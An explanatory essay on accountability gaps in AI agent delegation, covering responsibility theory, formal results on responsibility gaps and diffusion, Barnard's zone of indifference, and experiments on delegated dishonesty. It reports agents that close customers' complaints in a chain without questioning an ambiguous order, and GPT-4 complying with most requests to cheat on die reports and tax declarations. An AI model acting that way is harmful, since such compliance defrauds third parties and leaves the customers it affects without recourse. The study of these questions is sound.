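# Accountability gaps when AI agents act for people: the zone of indifference and the diffusion of responsibility

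## AI agents, delegation and kinds of responsibility

An accountability gap opens when software acts on someone's behalf, the outcome harms another person, and nobody clearly has to answer for it. Part of this problem, known as the problem of many hands, is older than computers: bureaucracies and large companies have long caused harms that no single employee brought about. Software can now also take a general instruction, work out the steps and delegate some of them to other software, so the person who gave the instruction may never see the decision that caused the harm.

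### AI agents and their principals

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans, acts through tools and observes the results in a loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this loop to decide whether a system is an agent. By that test, a program that sends one prompt to a model and prints the answer is not an agent. They describe two layers of ordinary software around the model. The harness turns the model's output into actions, feeds the outcomes back, and can stop the loop until a human approves the next step. The scaffold gives the model particular tools, memory and services. Many copies of one design can run at once. Each running copy, or instance, has its own context (the text the model has in front of it at that moment), so two instances with the same model and instructions can do different things.

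The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. In their glossary, Reid and colleagues add that the agent's actions are "ultimately attributed" to the principal. A company could sensibly adopt that rule internally, but it settles by definition a question that philosophers have disputed for two decades. Reid and colleagues are more cautious about the agents themselves. When they say an agent "plans", they mean that its output would count as planning if it came from a person, without implying that the agent has understanding, intent or moral agency.

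### How a task passes down the chain

A retailer's manager has 900 refund claims to clear by Friday. She gives the job to an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The orchestrator starts three worker agents and gives each one 300 claims and a copy of the refund policy. The policy allows refunds "within 30 days" but leaves open whether the days run from the order or the delivery. Two workers count from the order, and the third counts from the delivery, as the retailer intended.

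For example, a customer whose parcel took six days to arrive asks for her money back 33 days after ordering, which is 27 days after delivery. She is entitled to a refund, but she gets it only if her claim went to the third worker. Either of the other two would refuse her, while her neighbour with an identical claim may be paid. The orchestrator combines the three sets of results and reports that 900 claims were cleared on time.

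The delegation chain is the sequence of handovers from the principal, through one or more agents, to the agent that acts. Here it runs from the retailer, through its manager, to the orchestrator and then to a worker. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating means assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. In their view, current systems mostly divide up tasks and neglect authority, responsibility and accountability.

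Instructions, permissions and context all pass down the chain of delegation. The instructions are usually written in ordinary prose. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent which creates another should generally pass on only a subset of its own permissions. For example, an agent handling refunds might be able to read orders and approve payments but not edit the policy. The sender may also pass on only part of the context.

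A good deal of context is lost when one agent hands a task to another. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes on an accurate summary, but it includes no departure city. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues propose a form with fixed fields, so that an empty field for the departure airport prompts the booking agent to stop and ask. A form would help less with the refunds, because the order date and delivery date would both be filled in for each claim, and the problem is the rule that connects them.

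The workers also don't receive what the retailer's staff knew but never wrote down, including their habit of counting from delivery, and they can't see each other's work. Each has its own 300 claims and its own reading of the policy. Unless somebody builds a way to compare them, the first worker can't tell from its context that the third has read the same words differently. Reid and colleagues list this scattering of information across many contexts, with no single record of the whole, as a risk factor in its own right. They add that receiving agents tend to assume that a request from further up the chain has the principal's approval.

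Arrangements like the retailer's were still unusual in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues report from their talks with industry that few organisations deliberately connected agents to one another. The main exception was coding tools that start workers to handle parts of a job in parallel. Agents that dealt with customers mostly had narrow jobs, and when one handed a query to another it passed on the entire original context, which left little room for misunderstanding. The refund example goes a step beyond that practice, but passing on the entire context would not have prevented the problem, because all three workers had the whole policy and it was ambiguous.

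### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Asking who is responsible for the refusals combines several questions. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished role, causal, capacity and liability senses of "responsibility". *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) starts from his classification. Responsibility here means a relation to an outcome, by cause, role or fault, that lets us ascribe the outcome to somebody.

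- **Causal responsibility** belongs to whatever made the outcome happen. A worker has it, and so does a faulty brake.
- **Role responsibility** comes with a job or an office. The manager has it for refunds whether or not she touches a claim.
- **Moral responsibility** is the kind that makes blame or praise fair. On the usual account it requires that the person knew the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise.
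- **Accountability** means being obliged to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.
- **Liability** is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty.

A case from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), the paper that gave the philosophical debate its name, shows that a person can have some of these kinds of responsibility without the others. A NASA technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars. A sandstorm hides the ground, and the radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole and is lost. The technician has causal responsibility, because their commands sent it there, and role responsibility, because steering was their job. But the technician could neither see the hole nor react in time, and Matthias concludes that we would not hold them responsible for the loss, in the moral sense. The technician could still be accountable,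 since a review board might request the command log and ask why the vehicle was driven in a storm. Society absorbs the cost of such accidents, Matthias observes, for instance through taxes or insurance, so people who had no part in the loss pay for it.

There can also be fault without causation. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a design for a system to audit groups of machines, borrows the elements of duty, breach, causation and harm from negligence law. Treating these separately makes it possible to find that somebody breached a duty but that the breach changed nothing. Suppose the retailer's manager had promised to check 20 of the 900 decisions and forgot. If her sample would have come entirely from the third worker's pile, where the count was right, she broke her promise, but keeping it would not have helped the wrongly refused customers.

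Software fits only the first line or two of this scheme well. An AI agent can cause a refusal, hold an assigned role and produce a paragraph of reasons on request, but it cannot face consequences. Reid and colleagues point out that agents' identities are transient and that dismissal and liability do not deter them. They conclude that an identifiable party should be answerable for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits placed on it.

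### Matthias's argument about learning machines

Matthias doubted that such a party always exists. He begins with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. The operating manual sets the boundary between the two because it describes what the machine will do and so transfers control to the operator. Even with a candle, he notes, the user is at fault for burning the house down, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes.

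Learning machines make responsibility harder to assign, because the rules they follow change while they are in use. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer did not program that behaviour and could not have predicted it, and the people using the building had no control over it. The delay was not a flaw in the usual sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias adds that human supervision is often impossible, because the machine is too fast or knows more than its supervisor, and that society will not give such machines up. If responsibility requires control, and nobody has enough control, there is a growing class of harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. He calls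 this the responsibility gap.

Only some of this applies to the refund workers. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a job, so the two workers that counted the 30 days from the order had not learned to do so from earlier customers. The points about opacity and speed apply better. Nobody can inspect the weights and see how a model will interpret "within 30 days", and nobody can follow 900 decisions as they happen. But Matthias's argument requires an outcome that nobody could have foreseen, and here a careful reader could have found the ambiguity in one line of the policy on Monday morning.

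### Four gaps instead of one

The worry remains, because responsibility can fail for reasons unrelated to machine learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of at least four responsibility gaps, and that a sufficiently complex organisation can produce them with very little AI.

They call Matthias's own gap the *culpability gap*, in which things go wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Their example is an automated car crash involving a driver, a manufacturer, a software company, a machine-learning supplier, data from thousands of other drivers, a standards agency and a traffic regulator. They care about the gap partly because people who can count on a good excuse have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

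The *moral accountability gap* is a lack of explanation, whether or not anyone is to blame. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. In the refund case, an employee on the telephone can truthfully tell the refused customer that the system decided, but cannot explain why her neighbour got a refund.

The *public accountability gap* opens when officials can no longer give the explanations they owe to a public forum. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how automation moves discretion from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms that citizens cannot question. A tax office that cleared its refund claims in the same way as a retailer would owe the public this kind of explanation, although the retailer does not.

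The *active responsibility gap* arises before anything goes wrong. People who design, use or manage a system may not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or may lack the training or courage to act on it. This gap fits the retailer best. Somebody should have read the policy with the workers in mind before the claims went out, but the manager and the vendor may well have each assumed the other would do it.

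### The reply that somebody chose to deploy the system

The main reply to Matthias is that somebody decided to put the machine into service, had control at that moment, and should answer for what follows, much as a person who gives a job to an unreliable assistant answers for the choice of assistant. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) make a related argument in *The risks of autonomous machines* and deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some harms by machines are blameless, and that blame for the rest is indirect and falls on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the concern should be whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

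Matthias anticipated part of this. He allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning of the dangers, but he separates that from responsibility for the particular stranded executive, and adds that a safer system may not have been available. So the disagreement is largely about how far responsibility for deploying a system extends to what the system then does. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare machines with bridges. A bridge may collapse without anyone being culpable, and society accepts this if the builders took every reasonable precaution and kept the risk as low as was technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are tolerable, but object that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, because nobody has yet established what reasonable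 care means for AI, as engineers have for bridges.

For the refunds, the reply that somebody chose mostly works. The risk was foreseeable, a trial run on a few dozen claims would have taken little effort, and whoever skipped it made a choice. But several parties made choices, and the reply doesn't identify which of them to hold responsible.

- **The manager** gave the instruction and set the deadline. She can answer that nobody warned her of a second reading and that she could not have read 900 decisions by Friday.
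- **The retailer** wrote the policy, bought the system and keeps the money from the wrongly refused claims. It has the widest authority, though no single person in it need have known both what the policy meant and how the workers would use it.
- **The agent vendor** built the orchestrator and so influenced whether workers ask about an unclear rule or guess. Where a vendor runs the agent for its customer, Reid and colleagues treat the two as jointly deploying it. The vendor will reply that it does not write its customers' refund policies.
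- **The model developer** trained the model that settled on a reading without asking. It has probably never heard of the retailer.

Du and Chen, writing about factories and warehouses, expect the insurer and the regulator to join the quarrel as well.

### Where responsibility can be lost

In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) identifies three ways accountability fails in systems of agents: decisions are spread over many agents, evidence is fragmented, and it becomes unclear who is responsible. He derives these by analysis and leaves testing them to later work.

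1. The excuses of all four parties may hold at once, which leaves nobody at fault, or several may fail, which leaves several parties at fault and each pointing at the others.
2. The orchestrator passes the policy down without querying it, and the workers accept it in the same way.
3. Each worker settles "within 30 days" alone, and nobody compares the results.
4. If the retailer adds an agent to check the decisions, the workers may leave doubtful cases for the checker while the checker relies on the workers.
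5. When a customer complains, the records may lie partly with the retailer, partly with the vendor and partly with the developer, and may not show which reading a worker used.
6. The manager's name is on 900 decisions that she had no time to read, so the blame may settle on her because she is the easiest person to find.
7. Courts worked out their rules on acting through others, and on causing harm together, for people and companies. A worker is neither.
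8. The vendor's contract may leave the retailer with the whole loss, including any part that the vendor caused.
9. Nobody decided, before the claims went out, who could settle an open point in the policy and who would pay if the answer was wrong.

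## When nobody is responsible and when several are

In the refund case, nobody may be at fault, or several parties may be. Pavel Naumov, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and his collaborators have defined both situations exactly. Their papers study collective decision mechanisms, procedures in which the choices of several parties (people, companies or AI agents) together determine an outcome.

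### The power to prevent a harm

The definitions build on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have acted differently. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed this principle in a 1969 paper. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, make "could have acted differently" precise. They call a party counterfactually responsible for a harm if the harm happened and the party could have taken an action that would have prevented it, whatever the others did at the same time or later.

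Jiang and Naumov's test is demanding because the party must have been able to guarantee that the harm would not happen, whatever everyone else did. The "but for" test in law requires only that the harm would not have happened if the party had acted differently and everyone else had done what they actually did.

A mechanism has a gap if some harm can occur for which nobody is counterfactually responsible. It has diffusion if some harm can occur for which two or more parties are counterfactually responsible. Diffusion in this formal sense does not depend on how responsible anybody feels.

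The Yellow Light mechanism comes from an accident involving Naumov's uncle. He braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind hit him and broke his neck, though he recovered. The lorry was too heavy for its driver to avoid the collision by braking.

| | Lorry driver brakes | Lorry driver continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncle brakes** | collision | collision |
| **Uncle continues** | no collision | no collision |

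The uncle could have guaranteed avoiding a collision by driving on, whereas nothing the lorry driver could do would have guaranteed it. So every collision has exactly one responsible party, and the mechanism has neither a responsibility gap nor diffusion of responsibility.

Jiang and Naumov take the next example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Two factories stand on a river, and the fish die only if both pollute it.

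| | B pollutes | B does not pollute |
|---|---|---|
| **A pollutes** | fish die | fish live |
| **A does not pollute** | fish live | fish live |

Either factory could have saved the fish on its own, so when they die both are responsible. This is diffusion.

If there is a third factory and pollution from any two is enough to kill the fish, there is a gap when all three pollute, because none of them could have prevented the harm alone. A can point out that B and C would have killed the fish without it, and B and C can each make the same argument.

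The gap remains even when only A and B pollute. Under the "but for" test, both would be responsible, since the fish would have lived if either had not polluted. But if the factories choose at the same moment, A has no action that guarantees the fish will live, because B and C might both pollute.

### Moving in turn

Jiang and Naumov point out that a gap often shrinks when agents choose in a fixed order, because those who choose later know more. The table shows who is responsible in the three-factory case.

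| Who pollutes | All choose at once | A chooses first, then B, then C |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | nobody | nobody |
| A and B | nobody | nobody |
| A and C | nobody | C |
| B and C | nobody | B and C |

When A and C pollute, C has seen that one factory has already polluted and that its own choice will decide whether the fish die. When B and C pollute, either could have kept the fish safe by not polluting. A, which chooses first, is never responsible, because B and C can always kill the fish without it.

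Some responsibility gaps remain no matter who decides first. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it, but the board could not have guaranteed clemency because the governor might have refused. If the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the execution, and the same would be true if the governor had decided first.

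The retailer's three workers choose at the same time and cannot see each other's choices. Mohsen and Naumov (2026) discuss a similar factory example in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* and call this arrangement "probably the worst option" for making individuals responsible.

### Why avoiding shared responsibility leads to a single decider

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, ask what a mechanism must look like if two parties are never responsible for the same result. They call a party a dictator at some point in the process if, from there, it can secure any of the possible results whatever the others do. In an elected dictatorship, every path through the process reaches a point where some party is a dictator. Their theorem is that every mechanism without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. If there are only two parties, one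 of them must be a dictator from the start. The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The parties move one at a time, and each knows all the earlier moves.
- The process is a finite tree of choices, with no element of chance.
- At least two results are possible.
- Responsibility counts for good results as well as bad ones, so a party that could have blocked a good law is partly to thank for it.

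The proof begins by merging consecutive moves by the same party and removing duplicate options, which leaves everyone's powers unchanged. Suppose an early mover could steer the process into a branch where "yes" is no longer possible, but steers it into another branch, where somebody else makes the last choice and picks "yes". The early mover could have prevented that result by steering the other way, and the last mover by picking something else, so both are responsible. Ruling this out requires keeping every result available on every branch until the last choice. Whoever makes that choice can pick any result, and is a dictator at that point. With two parties, the race to become dictator is a finite game in which one player can always force a win, so that player holds the power from the outset.

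The converse is false. Under the US Constitution, Congress is a dictator over bills in this sense, because it can reject a bill outright, or pass it and override a veto. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress then lets it die, either could have made it law, so both are responsible for its failure.

The condition about good results matters too. In the clemency case, no execution ever has two responsible parties, yet when the board refuses clemency, nobody was a dictator at any point along the way. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a grant of clemency has two responsible parties, either of whom could have blocked it. A majority vote of three people by paper ballot falls outside the theorem because the votes are simultaneous. It avoids diffusion only because no voter can guarantee anything, so nobody is ever responsible.

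Jiang and Naumov's proofs suggest that a single decider is still needed when only harms matter, if the parties each act once in a fixed order. If such a mechanism has neither a gap nor diffusion, then once the first party able to guarantee safety has moved, nothing the later parties do can change the outcome. Each harm therefore traces back to one party that settled the matter alone. Putting a named officer in charge is the obvious way to arrange this among people.

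Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, show that a yes-or-no mechanism with full information has no responsibility gap exactly when it is an elected dictatorship, even if some moves are simultaneous. This equivalence fails once there is a third possible result. They again consider responsibility for both results. In their example, launching American nuclear missiles requires the president's order and two officers simultaneously turning keys 12 feet apart. All three people are responsible for a launch, since any of them could have prevented it. If the country is attacked and no missile is launched, nobody is responsible, because none of the three could have guaranteed a launch. Similarly, if a retailer required two agents to approve every refund independently, both would be responsible for a wrongful payment, but neither would be responsible for a wrongful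 refusal.

In another of their examples, a dean can decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by ballot. No committee member is responsible for the result, but the dean is, whatever the committee decides, because she could have settled the question herself. This resembles the argument that whoever chose to deploy an AI system is responsible for what it does, though it depends on the dean having had a workable alternative to delegating.

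### How hard it is to check a mechanism

For three factories, a table of eight rows is enough to find every gap. With thirty parties and two actions each, the table would have more than a billion rows. Jiang and Naumov therefore assume a compact description, a logical formula γ that is true when no harm occurs. Writing v₁ to vₙ for the actions of the parties in order, the claim that party i could have prevented the harm is

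∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

which means that there is some action for party i such that, for all later actions, no harm occurs. A mechanism has no gap if, for every harmful combination of actions, this is true of at least one party. The whole statement has the pattern "for all, there is, for all", and deciding whether it is true is what computer scientists call a Π₃-complete problem, as hard as any problem with that pattern. Checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete, with the shorter pattern "for all, there is". Checking for both defects together is also only Π₂-complete, thanks to the fact that the first party able to guarantee safety must settle everything.

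No algorithm can solve all such problems in a time that grows polynomially with the length of the formula, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. This limit concerns the worst case, and small or simple systems may be easy to check. If the full tree of choices is already written out, checking it for a gap takes time polynomial in its size, but the tree can grow exponentially with the number of parties. So a company with dozens of workers cannot count on being able to test a draft arrangement for gaps. Before anyone could check an arrangement that includes AI agents, somebody would have to write γ for systems that act by producing text and calling tools, which is difficult because a single line can leave a lot open, as the refund policy did.

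### Options, outcomes and knowledge

The tables also leave out some choices. In the Yellow Light table, the lorry driver can only brake or continue, but he could have kept a longer distance earlier. If the table included that choice, he too could have prevented the collision, and two parties would be responsible instead of one.

Who is responsible depends as much on how the harm is described as on the list of options. In Mohsen and Naumov's version of the factory story, each of three factories must dump its waste into one of two neighbouring lakes, and two loads kill the fish in a lake. If the harm is the death of the fish in Lake B, the two factories that dumped there are both responsible, since either could have used its other lake. If the harm is the death of fish in any lake, and the factories choose simultaneously, nobody is responsible. Likewise, a worker that wrongly refused one customer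 a refund could have paid her, but no worker could have guaranteed that all 900 claims were decided correctly. A retailer could therefore make a responsibility gap appear by reporting the errors as a total.

The basic test also ignores what the parties knew. Naumov and Tao give the example of Bob, who draws one of two straws from Alice's hand. One straw would have given him the result he wanted, but he could not tell which. They propose that a party must have known *which* action would prevent the outcome. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) similarly distinguishes the power to avoid an outcome from that power combined with awareness of it. Under this requirement, gap-free mechanisms and elected dictatorships no longer match exactly. The refund workers were in Bob's position, since one reading of the policy was right but they had no information showing which. A worker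 that was able to stop and ask would have known it had a safe option.

Requiring a guarantee works poorly when outcomes depend partly on chance. An agent that catches 95 of 100 errors when it works properly cannot guarantee that it will catch any particular one, so it would never be responsible for an error, even one it did not try to catch. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the approach to probabilistic systems, which suits language models better.

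Fault plays no part in the test. The uncle braked at a yellow light, as careful drivers do, yet under the test he alone is responsible for his broken neck. The responsible party may also be software. Jiang and Naumov say in a footnote that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. That leaves open which owner or manufacturer would be responsible, so a mechanism with no formal gap can still have the gap that worried Matthias.

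### The dispute over alternative possibilities

Frankfurt stated the principle of alternative possibilities to attack it, and Mohsen and Naumov acknowledge that he gave examples where it fails. In the usual version, a man decides to commit a crime. Unknown to him, somebody has the means to make him do it if he wavers, but he never wavers, so nobody interferes. He could not have avoided the crime, yet he seems fully responsible because he acted for his own reasons. Philosophers still argue about whether such cases refute the principle.

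If they do, a formal gap does not show that nobody is to blame. When all three factories pollute, each can say that the fish would have died anyway because of the other two. The man in Frankfurt's story could offer a similar excuse. But we can reject this excuse without agreeing with Frankfurt. The principle concerns what people *did*, and each factory could have kept its waste out of the river. A defender of the principle can therefore hold all three responsible for polluting while doubting that any is responsible for the dead fish.

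Other definitions of responsibility can lead to different conclusions from the same facts. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three people who vote by paper ballot on whether to spare a cat, and all vote to kill it. None of them is counterfactually responsible. None is responsible under a rival "seeing to it" definition either, because no single vote made the death certain. Yet most people would hold all three responsible, and they are responsible under a "best-effort" definition, because none of them cast the vote that would have done most to save the cat.

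### Sharing responsibility on purpose

Jiang and Naumov treat diffusion as a defect because it can lead to a circle of blame, though they admit that having more people to blame may look like more accountability. Their objection is about how people behave when they share responsibility, and the definition gives it little support. Unlike Shapley values, the test does not divide responsibility into shares. Each of the two factories on the river could have saved the fish on its own, and the fact that the other could have too does not give either a better excuse.

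A year later Naumov argued for shared responsibility as a design goal. He and Mohsen say a mechanism has "peer k-oversight" if at least k parties are responsible for every harm. In their example, six factories dump one load each, one after another. There are three lakes, each factory can dump into either of two, and a lake's fish die only if it receives four loads. Three AI agents run the factories, each controlling one of the first three to dump and one of the last three. After three loads, either every lake has one and none can get to four, or one lake has two and is in danger. Two of the remaining factories, run by different agents, can dump into the endangered lake. Either agent can save the fish by choosing its factory's other lake, so both are responsible if the fish die.

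Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever k-oversight is possible, k agents are enough to provide it. They also give an algorithm that finds such an arrangement, or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the written-out process. If two agents are responsible for every harm, then whenever one faulty or rogue agent causes a harm, another agent had the power to stop it. But two agents with that power may each leave it to the other to act.

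### Responsibility for the gap itself

When nobody is responsible for an outcome, somebody may still be responsible for allowing that gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, use the example of a conference paper that nobody reviewed. If the chair assigned a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned nobody, there is a gap, and the chair has second-order responsibility for it. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, there is a gap at the second order too. They prove that when n parties each act once in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible at the nth order or below.

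Second-order responsibility doesn't always fall on a single agent. When all three factories pollute in turn and any two are enough to cause the harm, either A or B could have prevented the gap by holding back, because C's choice would then have decided the outcome. Both therefore have second-order responsibility, so closing the gap brings back the diffusion of responsibility.

Higher-order responsibility fits organisations well, because much of a manager's job is making sure every task is assigned to someone. Shi (2023) observes in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* that a first-order gap often means managers assigned tasks badly, while a second-order gap often means the leadership never defined the managers' roles. In the refund case, if the retailer never made it clear that the manager was supposed to get the policy clarified, the question of responsibility moves up to whoever should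 have made that clear.

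## How the zone of indifference passes errors down a chain of agents

An unclear rule does less damage when the people who receive it ask what it means. Whether they ask depends on which instructions they treat as open to question. Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell telephone company from 1927 to 1948, gave management theory's best-known account of this in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938).

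### Authority that rests on acceptance

Barnard argued that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. He thought people accept an order when four conditions hold together:

- They understand it.
- They believe it is consistent with the organisation's purpose.
- They believe it is compatible with their own interests as a whole.
- They are mentally and physically able to carry it out.

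People don't work through this list for every order. Many orders fall within what Barnard called the zone of indifference, the range of orders a subordinate carries out without question. A warehouse clerk told to stack returned goods on the left instead of the right will do it. She might object if the new place blocked the fire exit, and refuse if her supervisor wanted used goods relabelled as new.

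The more the rewards of belonging to an organisation exceed the burdens, the wider the zone and the more orders people accept without thinking. Barnard also distinguished the authority that comes with a position from the authority people grant to someone they consider able. A superior with both can get people to follow orders far outside the zone. Critics have objected that this account gives subordinates the power and leaves out how often executives coerce them.

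Herbert Simon adopted the idea in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), crediting Barnard but calling it the "zone of acceptance". His work on the limits of rationality helps explain why organisations need such a zone. Nobody knows all the consequences of a choice, and people consider only a few of the alternatives. An organisation copes by having some people settle questions that others take as given. Simon said authority serves to coordinate work, put decisions in the hands of people with expertise, and enforce responsibility. It could do little of this if employees reopened every question.

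According to the article *Barnard's Regret*, Barnard came to believe nearly two decades after his book that moral responsibility might guide people in organisations better than executive authority. The article proposes replacing self-interested indifference with ethical acceptance, so that members follow orders because they find them ethically acceptable. This would also help with accountability, since someone who accepted an order for a reason can give that reason later, unlike someone who was indifferent.

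### What sets the zone for an AI agent

Tomašev and colleagues apply Barnard's idea to AI agents. They write that safety filters and system instructions define the zone in current systems. Developers add the filters after a model's main training, and the instructions are standing text that the model receives before any particular task. The model complies with any request that doesn't trigger a hard violation.

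Barnard's conditions don't apply well to AI agents. An agent has no wages and no job to lose, so it lacks the balance of rewards and burdens that widens or narrows a person's zone. Its developer and the company that deploys it set the zone's width in advance. An employee may start questioning every order after one bad one, but a model's zone stays much the same until somebody retrains it or rewrites its instructions.

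An agent that doesn't know the organisation's purpose will also find it hard to judge whether an order serves it. A worker at the end of a delegation chain may have received only its own instruction, which it can check against general rules about harm but not against what the principal wanted. So a safety filter would not have caught the refund workers' misreading, because counting 30 days from the order date breaks no such rule.

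### Three permissible steps

Suppose the retailer's manager now tells an orchestrator, agent A, to clear out the "dead" complaints before Friday's review. By "dead" she means those from customers who have already received their money or given up.

1. A writes an instruction for agent B: find complaints with no activity for 60 days and have them closed.
2. B searches the complaints database. The only date it can search by is that of the customer's last message, so it lists 140 complaints whose customers have written nothing for 60 days. It sends the case numbers to agent C.
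3. C has permission to close complaints. It closes all 140 and sends each customer the standard closing letter.

Forty of those customers had stopped writing because the retailer had promised them an answer. They were still waiting for it when they received letters closing their cases.

None of the agents broke a rule, and each instruction was a fair version of the one before. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent in this position as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". They warn that a broad zone of indifference becomes more dangerous as delegation chains lengthen, because small mismatches with the principal's intent can spread quickly down the chain.

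The example also shows why the later agents were unlikely to notice the error. A had the manager's words but hadn't seen any of the complaints. B could have opened the complaints and found the unanswered promises, but it didn't know that the manager wanted only the abandoned ones closed. C had a list of numbers and a clear instruction. A had already replaced the vague phrase "dead complaints" with its own wording, so B and C never saw the ambiguity they could have asked about.

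Under Jiang and Naumov's test, all three agents are responsible for the closures, because any one of them could have prevented the closures by stopping. But this does little to help the customers, since none of the agents had an obvious reason to stop.

### Deference to whoever gave the instruction

Large differences in rank make a subordinate even less likely to speak up. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *authority gradient* from aviation, where it describes a gap in experience and authority wide enough to impede communication and cause errors. A junior pilot who sees the captain make a mistake may keep quiet. Researchers have since studied the problem in medicine, where they attribute a significant share of errors to how senior practitioners supervise.

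The gradient also leads those giving instructions to make mistakes. A senior doctor may overestimate what a new colleague knows and give an order that leaves out information the colleague needs. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a capable agent could similarly overestimate the agent it delegates to and give it a task that is too hard.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that the receiving agent may be reluctant to challenge, modify or reject a request, whether it comes from a person or another agent. Training inclines models to follow instructions and to agree with whoever is addressing them (sycophancy). If Tomašev and colleagues are right, other agents defer to an agent in the middle of a chain although nobody decided to give it that authority. C, for example, acts on B's list as though the manager had signed it, even though she never made B her deputy.

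For actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or emailing an outsider, they recommend steeper authority gradients. They also recommend liability firebreaks, points where an agent must either accept liability for everything downstream or go back to the principal. A steeper gradient may simply mean a clearer chain of command, which would help. But if steep gradients keep subordinates quiet, steeper ones would silence them on the tasks where an unspoken doubt does the most harm.

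### Instructions to cheat

Closing the complaints was an honest mistake. Dishonest instructions are a harder test of how wide the zone is, because the agent has much more reason to notice that something is wrong. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on such instructions, covering both the people who give them and the people or machines that carry them out.

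Most of the experiments used a die-roll game. Participants saw ten rolls, reported the results, and earned one US cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totaled 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program through one of three interfaces.

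| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | reported the ten rolls | 95% |
| Rules | chose the number to report for each face of the die | about 75% |
| Examples | chose one of three datasets to train the program | about 50% |
| Goal | set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those who had the option delegated, whichever interface they had, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first study.

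Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. To cheat by writing rules, a participant has to specify that a one be reported as a six. With the dial, they only have to indicate that they want more profit, and the program works out how to get it. Many business instructions are closer to the dial. A manager who tells an agent to reduce the cost of refunds can later say, truthfully, that they never told it to refuse valid claims.

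Something similar may already have happened outside the laboratory. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release about the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, mentions a ride-hailing company's pricing algorithm that encouraged drivers to relocate to create a shortage and push up fares. The institute thinks nobody is likely to have told that system, or others like it, to cheat; they followed loosely defined profit goals.

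In the third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for at least some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. The researchers then gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, who could earn a bonus by doing what the writer intended.

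Humans and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When told to cheat fully, humans complied in 42% of cases and GPT-4 in 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The gap remained when the researchers gave machines the instructions written for humans and humans those written for machines, so it was not caused by how people write to machines.

A fourth study replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned income by sorting numbers and then declared it, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. Human agents complied with 26% of the requests to cheat fully by declaring nothing, and GPT-4 complied with 61%. Here the people writing the instructions did want slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they intended a machine to declare 82.9% of the income and a human to declare 85.0%.

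The human figures may be lower than they would be in a workplace. According to Barnard, people with little to gain from an organisation have a narrow zone of indifference. Participants in an online experiment had only a small bonus to lose and no job to protect. An employee with a mortgage and a demanding boss might comply far more than 42% of the time.

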